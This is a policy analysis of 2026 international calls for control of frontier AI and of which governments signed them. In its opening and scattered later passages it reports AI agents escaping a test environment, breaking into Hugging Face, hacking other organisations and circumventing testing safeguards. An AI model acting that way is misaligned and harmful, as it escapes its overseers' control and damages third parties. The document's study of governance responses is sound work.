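The organisers based their argument on the summer's incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety executive, put the chance above 10 per cent. Days later the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development.

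*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the statement published by Stubb's office, refers to the incidents without naming any company. It has three demands. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols with mandatory testing before release, and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure every region has access to scientific expertise. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

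These demands are weaker than their wording suggests. Testing is "mandatory" only within protocols that companies are supposed to write, and no signatory promises a law requiring it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding, sets no thresholds and creates no agency. The organisers also chose not to ask for a pause or slowdown, according to the Greek technology site Infocom, which draws on an interview Stubb gave to POLITICO.

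Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that governments were losing control of the companies, not of the technology. He said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could already enforce existing laws and threaten executives with prison. This is a fair complaint about the European signatories in particular, because the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for the most capable models and so had a stronger means of control than a joint statement.

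Still, some of the call's wording barely qualifies as catastrophic-risk language. It describes AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards", a way of evading human oversight, but does not mention weapons of mass destruction. The Paris and New Delhi summit texts contained no comparable language.

The launch list has 22 names but covers 20 countries, because two of those listed are Finnish and one is Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gives 21 countries, probably because she counted both Finns. Eleven are European: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain and Moldova. The others are Australia, Canada, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Turkey, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

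The organisers left the statement open for more leaders to endorse. Two days after the launch, Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that South Korea, Japan, India, France and Britain had not signed, but warned against treating this as opposition. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) still counted 20 countries and called Britain "noticeably absent". The evidence that the other four had still not signed is weaker, because a late endorsement might have attracted little press.

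### The Paris call and the San Francisco Declaration

On 9 November, President Macron held a video meeting on the risks of AI with leaders from Britain, Canada, Norway, the Netherlands, Finland and Japan, as well as US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*. Six states then signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), which relays a statement from the Canadian prime minister's office, also lists ten companies and four civil-society groups. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI but not Google or Meta, as the Canadian technology site BetaKit noted.

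The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, clearer accountability, and better sharing of information and early warnings. The companies also promised to disclose known risks and build in ways to shut models down. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) reports that the evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, but that the French presidency gave no timetable or penalties. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call lacked enforcement power.

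Five of the six states had already signed the September call, and the only new signatory was France, the host. France listed the September call and the company commitments from the Seoul summit as part of the groundwork for its own text (Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026)). It therefore seems unlikely that France stayed out in September because it objected strongly to the contents.

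The San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity is instead about protecting technology from theft and protecting ports, networks and power supplies from sabotage (full text in Tulsa Today, *Secure Foundations*, 2026). Ten countries signed it on 15 November at a meeting of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind chips and AI: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. The declaration mentions the misuse of sensitive technologies, and one of its five proposed working groups would deal with security and resilience. But it contains no commitment to test models, set capability thresholds or report when a model escapes control.

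The declaration's many references to "super intelligence" are not a warning, because some participants use the term to mean AI, according to a footnote. Daily Excelsior's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Safeguard AI Supply Chains* reports that Trump had signed an executive order renaming artificial intelligence. The declaration is separate from the San Francisco AI Declaration that President Lee Jae-myung delivered in July.

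| State | September call | Paris call | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | No | No | Yes |
| Japan | No | No, but took part in the meeting | Yes |
| India | No | No | Yes |
| Britain | No | No, but took part in the meeting | Yes |
| France | No | Yes, as host | No |
| Singapore | Yes | No | Yes |
| Australia | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | No | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | No |
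| Norway | Yes, as initiator | Yes | No |
| Finland | Yes, as initiator | Yes | No |

The table shows which of these eleven states signed each text at its launch, and none is known to have signed later. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the supply-chain declaration soon, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). If the Netherlands did, it would be the first to have signed all three texts.

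### Did Washington keep its partners away?

US allies had some reason to fear that signing the September call would annoy Trump. He had strongly opposed AI safety measures and, two days before the launch, vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, The Jakarta Post reported. In June he had also told Anthropic to block foreigners from its most advanced models. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that G7 leaders responded by discussing a "trusted partners" scheme that would restore access for some countries or companies. A government that hoped to become a trusted partner might have preferred not to stand out by signing.

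Singapore, Australia and the UAE signed the call and remained in Pax Silica. Australia and Singapore were among its founding members, along with Japan, South Korea and Israel (VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026)). Nothing suggests that Washington punished them for signing the call.

According to the UK government's list, 26 governments other than the United States endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement in 2024. They can be roughly compared because all of them had once accepted detailed warnings about severe risk. Eight of them signed the supply-chain declaration in November 2026, and three of those eight (38 per cent) had signed the September call. Of the other 18, six (33 per cent) had signed the call. The numbers are small, but Pax Silica partners do not appear to have been less willing to sign it than other governments.

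American disapproval also became a less plausible reason for not signing over the autumn. Bessent joined the Paris meeting, and VOA reports that he was planning talks with China about warning each other of AI safety problems and sharing methods of testing advanced systems. Britain and Japan also attended the Paris meeting but still did not sign.

US pressure could still have mattered more to South Korea or Japan, which rely on American troops for their defence, than to Singapore. The comparison shows that US partners do not always refuse to sign, but one foreign ministry could have declined because it worried about the US reaction.

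### AI ambitions at home

All five absent states hope to do more than use other countries' models. South Korea is about to fund its own frontier model, France has Mistral, and Britain hosts Google DeepMind's head office. A government that plans to build a frontier model might not want to endorse mandatory testing and outside evaluators.

This explanation is quite strong for South Korea. The call's first demand goes further than the AI Basic Act, under which the country's safety institute cannot delay a release. South Korean officials were also talking about "safe acceleration" at the time. Signing would have given domestic critics a text to quote when the government's own model was ready.

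However, Canada and the UAE have similar ambitions and signed. Canada fits this explanation particularly poorly, because its leading developer, Cohere, signed the Paris call alongside the government. Mistral signed too, so France's industrial policy evidently allowed promises about testing and shutdown when Macron was the host. Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, signed the Paris call although the Japanese government did not, so the government is very unlikely to have stayed out to protect that company.

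It is also hard to judge the burden of signing from a country's ambitions without knowing how close its companies are to the frontier. Mistral and Cohere were still below California's threshold in July 2026, so they could promise to test frontier models knowing that, for now, the promise might apply mainly to their American competitors.

### States with a platform of their own

None of the countries that had hosted an AI summit (Britain, South Korea, France and India) signed the September call. Neither did Switzerland, which will host the next summit, or Japan, which chaired the G7 when the group started the Hiroshima process on advanced AI.

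This might be a coincidence. All five hosts endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, and nine of its 27 governments signed the September call. If those nine had been drawn at random, the chance that none of them would be a host is

C(22, 9) / C(27, 9) ≈ 0.11

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. A pattern with an 11 per cent chance of arising by luck is suggestive at most, particularly since I noticed it only after seeing the list.

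What France and Britain did next is better evidence. France signed the equivalent text that it had organised itself. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the week of the September launch that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, as Stanciuc reported. A government with such a plan has something to lose by becoming one of twenty signatories to a Nordic initiative. It might also sincerely think that a broker should not commit to one group's text before the talks begin.

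Britain's absence is therefore poor evidence that it had stopped worrying about frontier AI. At the Paris meeting, Burnham offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute. Chatham House reports that in October his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would strengthen its cyber defences and consider legislation to make companies report serious AI incidents. Such a law would go further than the September call's request for shared reporting. Britain looks like one of Simmons's false negatives, a state that shares the values expressed in a text it has not signed.

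This explanation works less well for South Korea. The Lee government likes to convene meetings, but it had no rival initiative on frontier safety to protect, only plans for meetings on development and an institutional role in the UN dialogue on AI governance. The French text also mentioned with approval the commitments companies made at the Seoul summit, which might have encouraged a government looking for credit to sign. Perhaps France did not invite South Korea, as no South Korean is among the published names of participants, though those names are incomplete.

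### Timing and real disagreement

The American executives' warnings came in the second week of September and the call appeared on the 21st, so a government that needed several ministries to agree might have missed the launch. Sweden, the only absent Nordic country, was due to hold a general election on 13 September and may have had nobody in a position to sign. But short notice is a much weaker explanation for governments that still had not signed in November. By then, the remaining obstacle may have been that late signatories get little attention, which would deter a government seeking standing more than one worried about the risks.

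Some governments may have disagreed with the call. Japan has come closest to saying so. Libnanews reported that after the Paris meeting, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi supported closer exchanges on risk assessment and mentioned the expertise of Japan's AI safety institute, but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Japan seems to want technical cooperation without an international body that sets standards and verifies compliance. It could accept much of the second demand in the September call while rejecting the third.

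India's reasons are harder to establish. Its New Delhi declaration had emphasised national sovereignty and voluntary measures, which are hard to reconcile with international verification. The supply-chain declaration called for less in that respect, and one of its proposed working groups is on "pro-innovation" policy. Disagreement is a plausible explanation, but India does not seem to have said so publicly.

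None of the five governments appears to have published its reasons for not signing in September. Le Monde Informatique noted that France's minister for AI had not commented. Japan's position has to be inferred from a remark made two months later about another text, and South Korea's from its general policy.

General caution about declarations does not explain South Korea's absence from the September call, though. Its second vice foreign minister, Kim Jin-a, signed the supply-chain declaration in person three days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* reports that many saw the pact as an attempt to build a bloc without China, although a source told the newspaper that the text does not single China out. South Korea was willing to risk annoying China, its largest chip customer,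 for a declaration that served its industry and its alliance, but the September call offered it neither benefit.

### Norway, Finland and Singapore

Norway's ministers reasoned much as theories of small states would predict. Støre said that controlling the risk required political action and clear demands on technology companies, according to Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*. When an interviewer asked what an appeal would change, the digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, partly conceded the point but said that Norway had little choice except diplomacy when a few companies in a few countries control the research frontier. Norway gave up very little by signing, because it has no frontier developer. On 12 November it agreed with Britain to explore sharing methods for testing advanced AI, but the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement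 of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal obligations and makes the work depend on available resources. Støre also asked the G7 and Britain's coming G20 presidency to take the discussion further, because he thought they were more focused forums than the UN. Norway belongs to neither group, so a government that cared only about credit would be reluctant to hand them its initiative unless it expected an invitation.

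Finland's aims were broader than the text it helped write. Stubb told POLITICO that he was not a prophet of doom, but that he worried about biological weapons made with AI's help, cyberattacks by AI agents, and autonomous systems that kill. Of these, the call mentions only cyberattacks, and only the kind that had already happened. He preferred a new UN body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but left its form open to avoid putting off governments wary of the UN. He also wanted the United States and China to join eventually. These choices are consistent with wanting the largest possible coalition, but also with wanting to be known for assembling one. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which suggests that the policy was not Stubb's alone. Like Norway, Finland has no frontier developer to burden, and the call came with no new money for testing. Finland's main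 risk was diplomatic, since Stubb has cultivated a close relationship with Trump, but the call kept that risk small by not demanding a slowdown.

Singapore had the longest record of the three. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said it wanted to use AI for the benefit of its people, but that the risks "cross borders" and effective safeguards would need international cooperation. In April 2025, two months after the Paris summit had pushed severe risk to the margins, Singapore brought together more than 100 researchers from eleven countries, including the United States and China. They produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which sorted the technical work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. Singapore's willingness to keep working on the subject after it had gone out of fashion is evidence that it believed in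 the cause. The conference was also niche diplomacy, since it cost little and gave the city's name to a document that people in the field still cite. Singapore's institute has since tested AI agents with South Korea's, which takes engineers' time and brings less publicity. Singapore probably took the most diplomatic risk of the three by signing in September, because it depends on both Washington and Beijing and no other state in East or Southeast Asia signed. It limited that risk by joining the supply-chain declaration eight weeks later.

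The Straits Times wrongly reported that Singapore was the only Asian country to sign the statement. Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the UAE also signed, as did Turkey, most of which is in Asia. The mistake shows how easily a signature can be presented at home as a sign of national status, whatever the prime minister intended.

Canada was in some ways a more committed signatory than any of them. It signed both calls, and a Canadian company joined it in accepting the Paris commitments. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, also argued at Chatham House for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern secure, democratic technology. His plan closely ties safety to countries having more control over their own AI. This resembles South Korea's search for partners for its "K-AI", except that Canada also wants its partners to agree on oversight.

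### Shared alarm or standing?

Alarm after the summer's incidents explains the September call's date and contents well. The organisers described the incidents and asked for measures that would have helped: testing, outside evaluators and shared incident reports. Eight of the signatories (Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain and the UAE) had endorsed both the Seoul Ministerial Statement and the New Delhi declaration of February 2026. The New Delhi declaration avoided the word "risk", but seven months later these states signed a text about systems that evade their safeguards. Trump was president both times, so a change in American policy cannot explain the difference. Norway and Finland, rather than India, wrote the September text, which may explain some of it. But neither Nordic government launched such a call in February, when they had no incidents to cite.

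New evidence therefore seems to have mattered more for the 2026 calls than at any of the four summits. It may have had this effect partly because a government gains more standing by speaking about a danger when everyone is already discussing it.

Alarm explains much less about which states signed. Governments everywhere had read about Hugging Face, and several that did not sign were worried enough to respond in other ways. Britain considered compulsory incident reporting, South Korea prepared for cyberattacks, and the United States and China discussed an emergency channel.

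The desire for international standing helps explain who organised the texts and perhaps who avoided them. On the day of the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres publicly welcomed "the leadership" of Finland's president and Norway's prime minister (Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026)). He did not single out the other signatories. If recognition goes mainly to initiators, Norway and Finland had a good reason to start an initiative, France had a reason to start a different one, and Britain had a reason to wait for its G20 presidency.

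There is little evidence of either motive for most of the other signatories. Bahrain, Kazakhstan and Moldova signed neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul Ministerial Statement, though the hosts may never have invited them. They may have been alarmed, wanted to be seen with Germany and Canada, or signed because Stubb or Støre asked. Signing required so little that almost any reason could have been enough. The Paris call required slightly more of governments whose own developers took part, and only five of the September call's 20 countries signed it. Some of the other 15 may not have had the chance to sign at launch.

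South Korea's absence is a little more informative than most of these signatures. If its leaders had feared losing control of AI, they could easily have said so by signing the September call alongside respected states, without committing to slow down. If they had mainly wanted international standing, they had less reason to join as ordinary signatories, but it would have been odd to turn down an easy chance to appear beside Canada, Germany and Australia. Their industrial plans are the simplest explanation, because the call slightly threatened those plans and did nothing to advance them. This is an inference from South Korea's policy as a whole, and a single cable from its mission in New York could overturn it, for instance by showing that the Nordic organisers had asked too late.

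## Does safety language adopted for standing still change anything?

A government can sign a warning about AI that it does not believe and later have to act on it. If that happens often, the original motive matters less, because governments that wanted credit and governments that were afraid end up with the same policy. Research on European Union enlargement and human rights treaties suggests that insincere statements do sometimes bind governments, but the conditions that made them binding have been only weakly present in AI diplomacy.

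### How the European Union talked itself into enlarging

Schimmelfennig's *The Community Trap* asks why the EU opened membership talks with five Central and Eastern European countries in March 1998, when most of its members had little to gain. When the question first came up, only three of the twelve members (Britain, Denmark and Germany) wanted an early commitment. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland expected to lose farm and regional subsidies to poorer newcomers, and France feared that Germany would gain influence. The applicants could not force the EU to agree, because most of them did 40 to 65 per cent of their trade with the EU but they accounted for no more than about 5 per cent of its members' external trade.

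The first agreements, concluded in December 1991, reflected this imbalance. They opened trade in most industrial goods but protected farming, textiles, coal and steel, where the applicants could compete, and did not promise membership. Bargaining power explains this outcome well, but not why the members went further.

Schimmelfennig's answer is rhetorical action, the strategic use of norm-based arguments by an actor that may not hold the norm itself. The Community's founding treaty let any European state apply, and during the Cold War its leaders often said they stood for the whole continent. Saying so required nothing of them while communist governments ruled the east. After 1989 the applicants took these statements literally. They pointed out that the Community had admitted Spain and Portugal for political reasons, despite economic problems, and that keeping out Polish steel was inconsistent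 with ending the division of Europe. The Commission and the members that favoured enlargement repeated these arguments.

Opponents had no good reply. They could not reject the norm, because their own membership was based on it, and they could not easily discredit Václav Havel or Lech Wałęsa as democrats. They also could not object that the applicants were unready, because nobody was asking for immediate entry.

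Supporters also asked for little at a time. In 1991 France signed treaties with Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland that endorsed their hopes of joining the European Community, but it continued to obstruct any commitment by the Community itself. Hungary's prime minister then said publicly that he trusted the French president's word. In 1992 the Commission wrote a report that treated membership as an agreed goal, and the member states barely discussed the report. A year later they declared in Copenhagen that the associated countries would join. Each step made the next harder to refuse without losing credibility, which Schimmelfennig calls rhetorical entrapment.

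The opponents of enlargement stopped opposing it openly, but they had not changed their minds and went on fighting over minor trade concessions. Schimmelfennig concedes that he has no direct evidence that concern for their credibility silenced them. Some may have kept quiet because membership was years away and they still had a veto. But concern for credibility explains, as bargaining power does not, why the commitment survived even after the members failed to agree on the reforms it required.

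Applicants for EU membership still use rhetorical action. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement?* describes President Zelenskyy's campaign for Ukrainian membership as an example, though scholars are debating how well the method works now that geopolitics dominates the decision.

### Why AI summits have not set the same trap

France endorsed the Seoul ministers' plan to identify thresholds for severe risk, then hosted the summit that dropped it. The Central Europeans had exploited this kind of inconsistency against opponents of enlargement, yet France faced no obvious consequences. Anne Bouverot, who led the French preparations, had called catastrophic risk "science fiction". She was rejecting the norm itself, which the opponents of enlargement never dared to do.

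She could do so because France's place at AI summits does not depend on accepting that AI could be catastrophic, whereas its membership of the European Community depended on supporting liberal democracy in Europe. No government had said what the thresholds in the Seoul plan would be, so nobody could point to one that France had ignored. And no state had as much reason to keep reminding France of its words as Poland and Hungary once had. Every country without a frontier developer would benefit from stronger rules, but each could leave others to complain.

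A government that wants standing should be easier to hold to what it says about safety than one that doesn't care what others think. South Korea is a good candidate because its press has already compared its institute's six evaluators with Britain's 200, and a country that wants to be in the top three in AI may find that embarrassing. There is no evidence yet that the comparison has led to more evaluators.

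### The life cycle of a norm

Political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, norm entrepreneurs, who usually believe in the new standard, try to persuade states to accept it. Many norms never reach the tipping point, when enough states have accepted the norm for it to "cascade" through the rest. In this second stage, governments imitate each other because they feel pressure to conform and want legitimacy and esteem. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted.

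Women's suffrage followed this pattern. Campaigners needed more than eighty years, from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 to 1930, to win the vote in twenty countries. About 48 more countries followed in the next twenty years. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage movement, but afterwards some did with no domestic pressure.

On this account, a wish for standing is a normal part of how a norm spreads, and states that join for their reputation can make up much of the cascade. According to research on the bans on land mines and cluster munitions, some states' ambition to lead, and the praise they received for it, also got those norms moving early, against the wishes of great powers. If so, an AI norm might not need US approval to begin, though American and Chinese developers would have to comply before it made anyone much safer.

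The idea that governments should act against catastrophic AI risk is still at the first stage. Twenty-eight countries signed a warning of catastrophe in 2023, none of the main summit texts from 2025 or 2026 contained one, and twenty countries backed the September 2026 call. An early sign of a norm is that those who depart from it feel obliged to explain why. The United States, for example, has explained why it thinks it needs land mines in South Korea, which it would have little reason to do if nobody objected to them. By contrast, none of the five prominent governments missing from the September call appears to have published its reasons.

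### What happened to insincere human rights commitments

Human rights treaties offer a larger test, since many governments ratified them with little intention of complying. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) collected data on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberty and women's political representation in 166 countries over nearly forty years. She asked whether countries complied with the treaties they had joined, and whether they behaved better than their wealth, wars and level of democracy would predict.

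Countries that had ratified generally had better ratings than those that had not, but violations were common. Once Hathaway controlled for other influences, ratification was often associated with worse ratings than expected. She found no treaty reliably associated with better practice across all the countries that joined. Results were better in fully democratic countries, where ratification was associated with improvement.

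Hathaway's explanation is that a treaty both creates a legal duty and lets a government announce where it stands. If other states reward the announcement and nobody checks the conduct, a government can benefit without changing what it does. Ratifying may even relieve pressure that would otherwise have forced it to change. Hathaway did not claim to have proved this. She acknowledged that governments with worse records may be more inclined to ratify, and that outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that do. She also allowed that activists might use the commitments to win improvements over a longer period.

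Simmons was more optimistic. She combined statistics with case studies and concluded that ratification improves practice on average. She attributed the improvement more to people inside the country who have a stake in the rights than to the UN or other governments. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), in *Justice Lost!*, pointed to growing evidence that the treaties work best in stable or consolidating democracies, or where civil society is strong, and so may fail where people need them most. The political scientist Emily Ritter, in Vanderbilt University's *Human rights treaties benefit the world's most oppressed* (2019), argues that treaties can help in repressive countries too, because they lead citizens to expect less repression, so more of them protest, which constrains their leaders.

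These findings conflict less than they seem to, because an average can hide opposite effects. Suppose that ratification raises the rights score of each democracy by two points and lowers that of every other country by one point. In a sample of 40 democracies and 60 other countries, the average effect is (80 − 60) / 100, or +0.2. In a sample of 30 democracies and 70 other countries, it is (60 − 70) / 100, or −0.1. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether treaties help on average while agreeing about their effect on each country.

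The rest of the disagreement is harder to resolve because nobody can observe how a country that ratified would have behaved if it had not, and countries choose whether to ratify. Some researchers have therefore turned to experiments, but survey experiments measure people's opinions rather than government behavior.

For AI declarations, I put more weight on Hathaway's pessimism. The signatories took on no legal duty, so courts have nothing to enforce. Hathaway contrasts human rights treaties with an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting currency payments, which Simmons found had a significant effect on governments. Information about compliance with that rule is easy to get, but outsiders can rarely find out what an AI safety institute tested, let alone whether anyone acted on the results.

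### What the companies promised in Seoul

Companies promised more in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments than governments did in the summits' main texts. The sixteen developers that signed at the Seoul summit were mostly American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The others included Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral, two firms each from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and China's Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, setting thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explaining how the company would stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

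By the end of 2025, about a dozen companies had published frameworks. Some of them had joined after the summit, so several of the original sixteen had missed the deadline. South Korea's Naver published early but gave up little by doing so. The companies still did better than the ministers, who never published their own thresholds. Each company's promise was specific and dated, and anyone could check whether the document existed.

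Checking whether a company follows its framework is much harder. Schwab and colleagues report that organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test frontier models before release, under voluntary arrangements with developers. The evaluators say access is inconsistent and they get days rather than weeks to do the work. No law or guideline in the survey requires developers to let them in. A company can therefore satisfy the visible part of its promise by publishing a document, and it mostly judges for itself whether it has kept the rest.

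The EU has partly turned such promises into law. Its AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess that risk and carry out adversarial testing. A code of practice gives the details, including a written safety framework, but binds only the companies that sign it. The Seoul commitments may have made the code easier for companies to accept, but they did not lead to the Act, which EU governments had already negotiated.

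### The institutes lose the word "safety"

The Seoul summit also led to a network of AI safety institutes. Nine countries, including South Korea, Japan, Singapore, Canada and Kenya, launched it with the EU in San Francisco in November 2024. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Canada's institute has taken a similar name.

The network's new name suggests a narrower purpose. Its members can agree on how to measure what a model does without agreeing on whether the result is dangerous or what a government should do about it. Governments need a reliable way to measure capability before they can set a capability threshold. Although dropping the word "safety", which the Trump administration disliked, could be seen as a retreat, a network that keeps working without the word is more useful than one that breaks up over it.

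The bigger limitation is a lack of legal power. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions in the survey have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's institute, the best staffed of those described earlier, has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. Other governments are also building the capacity to test AI before they require anyone to undergo testing. The survey found 23 provisions that set up institutes, testing programmes and the like without such a requirement.

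Even so, the institutes are the best evidence that a body founded partly for show can matter later. When Norway and Finland launched their call in September 2026, the evidence available to governments included the British institute's account of agents misbehaving during its tests. Sunak may have wanted an institute to make Britain look important, but its engineers would have recorded the same events whatever his motive.

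### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

If the summits' warnings had entrapped governments, their laws should by now contain something similar. Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on general-purpose AI in twenty AI middle-power jurisdictions, counting the EU as one. By 30 July 2026 they had found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills containing 382 relevant provisions. Only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law.

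| Area | What the survey found | How far it reaches developers |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing large-scale risks | Provisions in 16 jurisdictions | Binding, economy-wide duties in the EU and South Korea only |
| Testing and verification | 136 provisions, six of them binding | Two binding duties, one in the EU and one in South Korea |
| Prohibitions | 127, of which 90 concern uses and 24 capabilities | No ban names a capability threshold at which it applies |
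| Reporting serious incidents | 27 provisions; ten jurisdictions have none of their own | Binding duties in the EU only |

The entry for testing in South Korea is doubtful. According to the survey's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, but the survey's detailed findings count Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act as such a duty.

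Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions surveyed had endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, but very little of its language on severe risk appears in their laws. The survey found only one prohibition on AI that helps with weapons of mass destruction, and none on offensive cyber capability. Nearly three quarters of the prohibitions on loss of control come from the United Arab Emirates, mostly from documents with no legal force. South Korea is the only jurisdiction outside the EU with binding duties to assess risk before release, but its Act does not name any catastrophic danger.

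A purchasing rule in the Australian state of New South Wales is one of the closest matches to the ministers' warnings. It requires state agencies to ask whether an AI system can be shut down without resisting, and whether it shows signs of deception or self-preservation. This is a real duty, but it falls on the agency that uses the system, not the company that built it.

Twenty-six months is a short time to pass laws, and the survey may understate what governments do. It left out defence and national security, and it recorded what documents require, not what happens in practice. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". Japan, which has no binding law of this kind, may therefore get more compliance than a country that doesn't enforce its statute. Still, the survey offers little evidence that signing in Seoul committed governments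 to much at home.

### Should middle powers lead on safety at all?

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that safety advocates have treated middle powers as a way to influence the United States and China, and that this approach doesn't work. He writes that "the heyday of governing the US from outside its borders is over." The EU has repeatedly delayed enforcing parts of its AI Act, and if a rule seriously hurt an American developer, the company could ask Washington to retaliate. He thinks rules with effects abroad work best when few politicians are paying attention, which is no longer true of AI.

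Leicht also thinks the attempt does harm. American opponents can dismiss safety as a European import, and governments at home learn to distrust advisers who want them to use their limited influence on a global cause. He wants advocates to help middle powers defend themselves against misuse, avoid economic ruin if AI replaces their workers, and keep the world stable while others build the technology. A stronger middle power might one day influence how AI is developed.

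The best reply to Leicht is that defence at home cannot deal with every danger. Better software patches would help South Korea against a cyberattack, but they would do much less against a model that its developer could no longer control. His claim that advocates' reputations suffer also rests largely on his own impression. Singapore, Australia and the UAE signed the September call and stayed in Washington's supply-chain group, with no sign of punishment. South Korea already puts its national interest first, so his advice would change little there, except perhaps to increase the cyber defence budget.

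LaForge and Orr propose a more forceful approach, in which middle powers would make access to their markets depend on safety tests. This would give a state without its own AI developer something to withhold. The threat to withhold access is much more credible from the EU, or from a group of countries, than from one small market that a company could afford to leave.

Schwab and colleagues report a disagreement over whether the EU's AI rules will spread abroad as its data-protection law did. That law spread because companies had to rebuild their systems to comply and then had no reason to run a laxer version elsewhere. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply extra paperwork only where a law demands it. Others answer that the EU's code of practice deals with the model itself, which is too expensive to customise for each market. To have influence abroad, the proposed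 market-access rule would therefore have to require tests of the model as well as documents. Even that rule would not cover what happens in a company's laboratory before a model is sold. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, did so during a test.

Writers at the Carnegie Endowment, Brookings and Chatham House have stressed access, bargaining power or coordination. The case for access became stronger in June 2026, when Washington restricted foreigners' use of Anthropic's most advanced models. A government that cannot use a model can neither benefit from it nor test it. But access granted as a favour may make a government reluctant to criticise whoever grants it.

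Bargaining power would reduce that dependence. South Korea has some because it makes memory chips, and other countries have some through their own positions in the chip supply chain. Leicht agrees that this leverage is real but calls using it economically suicidal. South Korea, for example, would be cutting off its own best customers. A threat might still win something modest, such as early access for testing, because a developer would give up much less by granting that than by losing its supply of chips.

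Coordination would let small markets act as one large one. According to Schwab and colleagues, Chatham House authors think that meaningful global coordination is blocked as long as private companies hold the data on what models can do, rivals refuse binding commitments and institutions cannot enforce anything. They expect it to become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only if there are existing institutions to build on. But somebody has to build those institutions first. Supporters of international "red lines" for AI similarly argue that an agreed text will be useful once politicians start to care. France's call in November 2026 gives some support to this argument, because it listed the Seoul commitments among its foundations, twenty-one months after the Paris summit had merely noted them.

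Leicht seems right that no middle power can dictate terms to American developers on its own, but that does not mean middle powers should leave the subject alone. Requiring companies to report serious incidents, for example, would serve both his agenda and that of the people he criticises, because a country needs to know about failures in order to defend itself. None of the surveyed jurisdictions outside the EU has a binding rule requiring such reports.

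### When words bind

A government seems more likely to keep safety commitments it did not mean when people at home want it to, when a body checks its compliance, or when the forum where it made them meets again.

| Case | People at home | A body that checks | A forum that meets again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU enlargement | Weak; most voters were unenthusiastic | Strong; the Commission | Strong; each summit built on the last | Reluctant members kept to the goal |
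| Human rights treaties | Strong in some democracies | Usually weak | UN committees review reports | Better practice mainly where people at home pressed for it |
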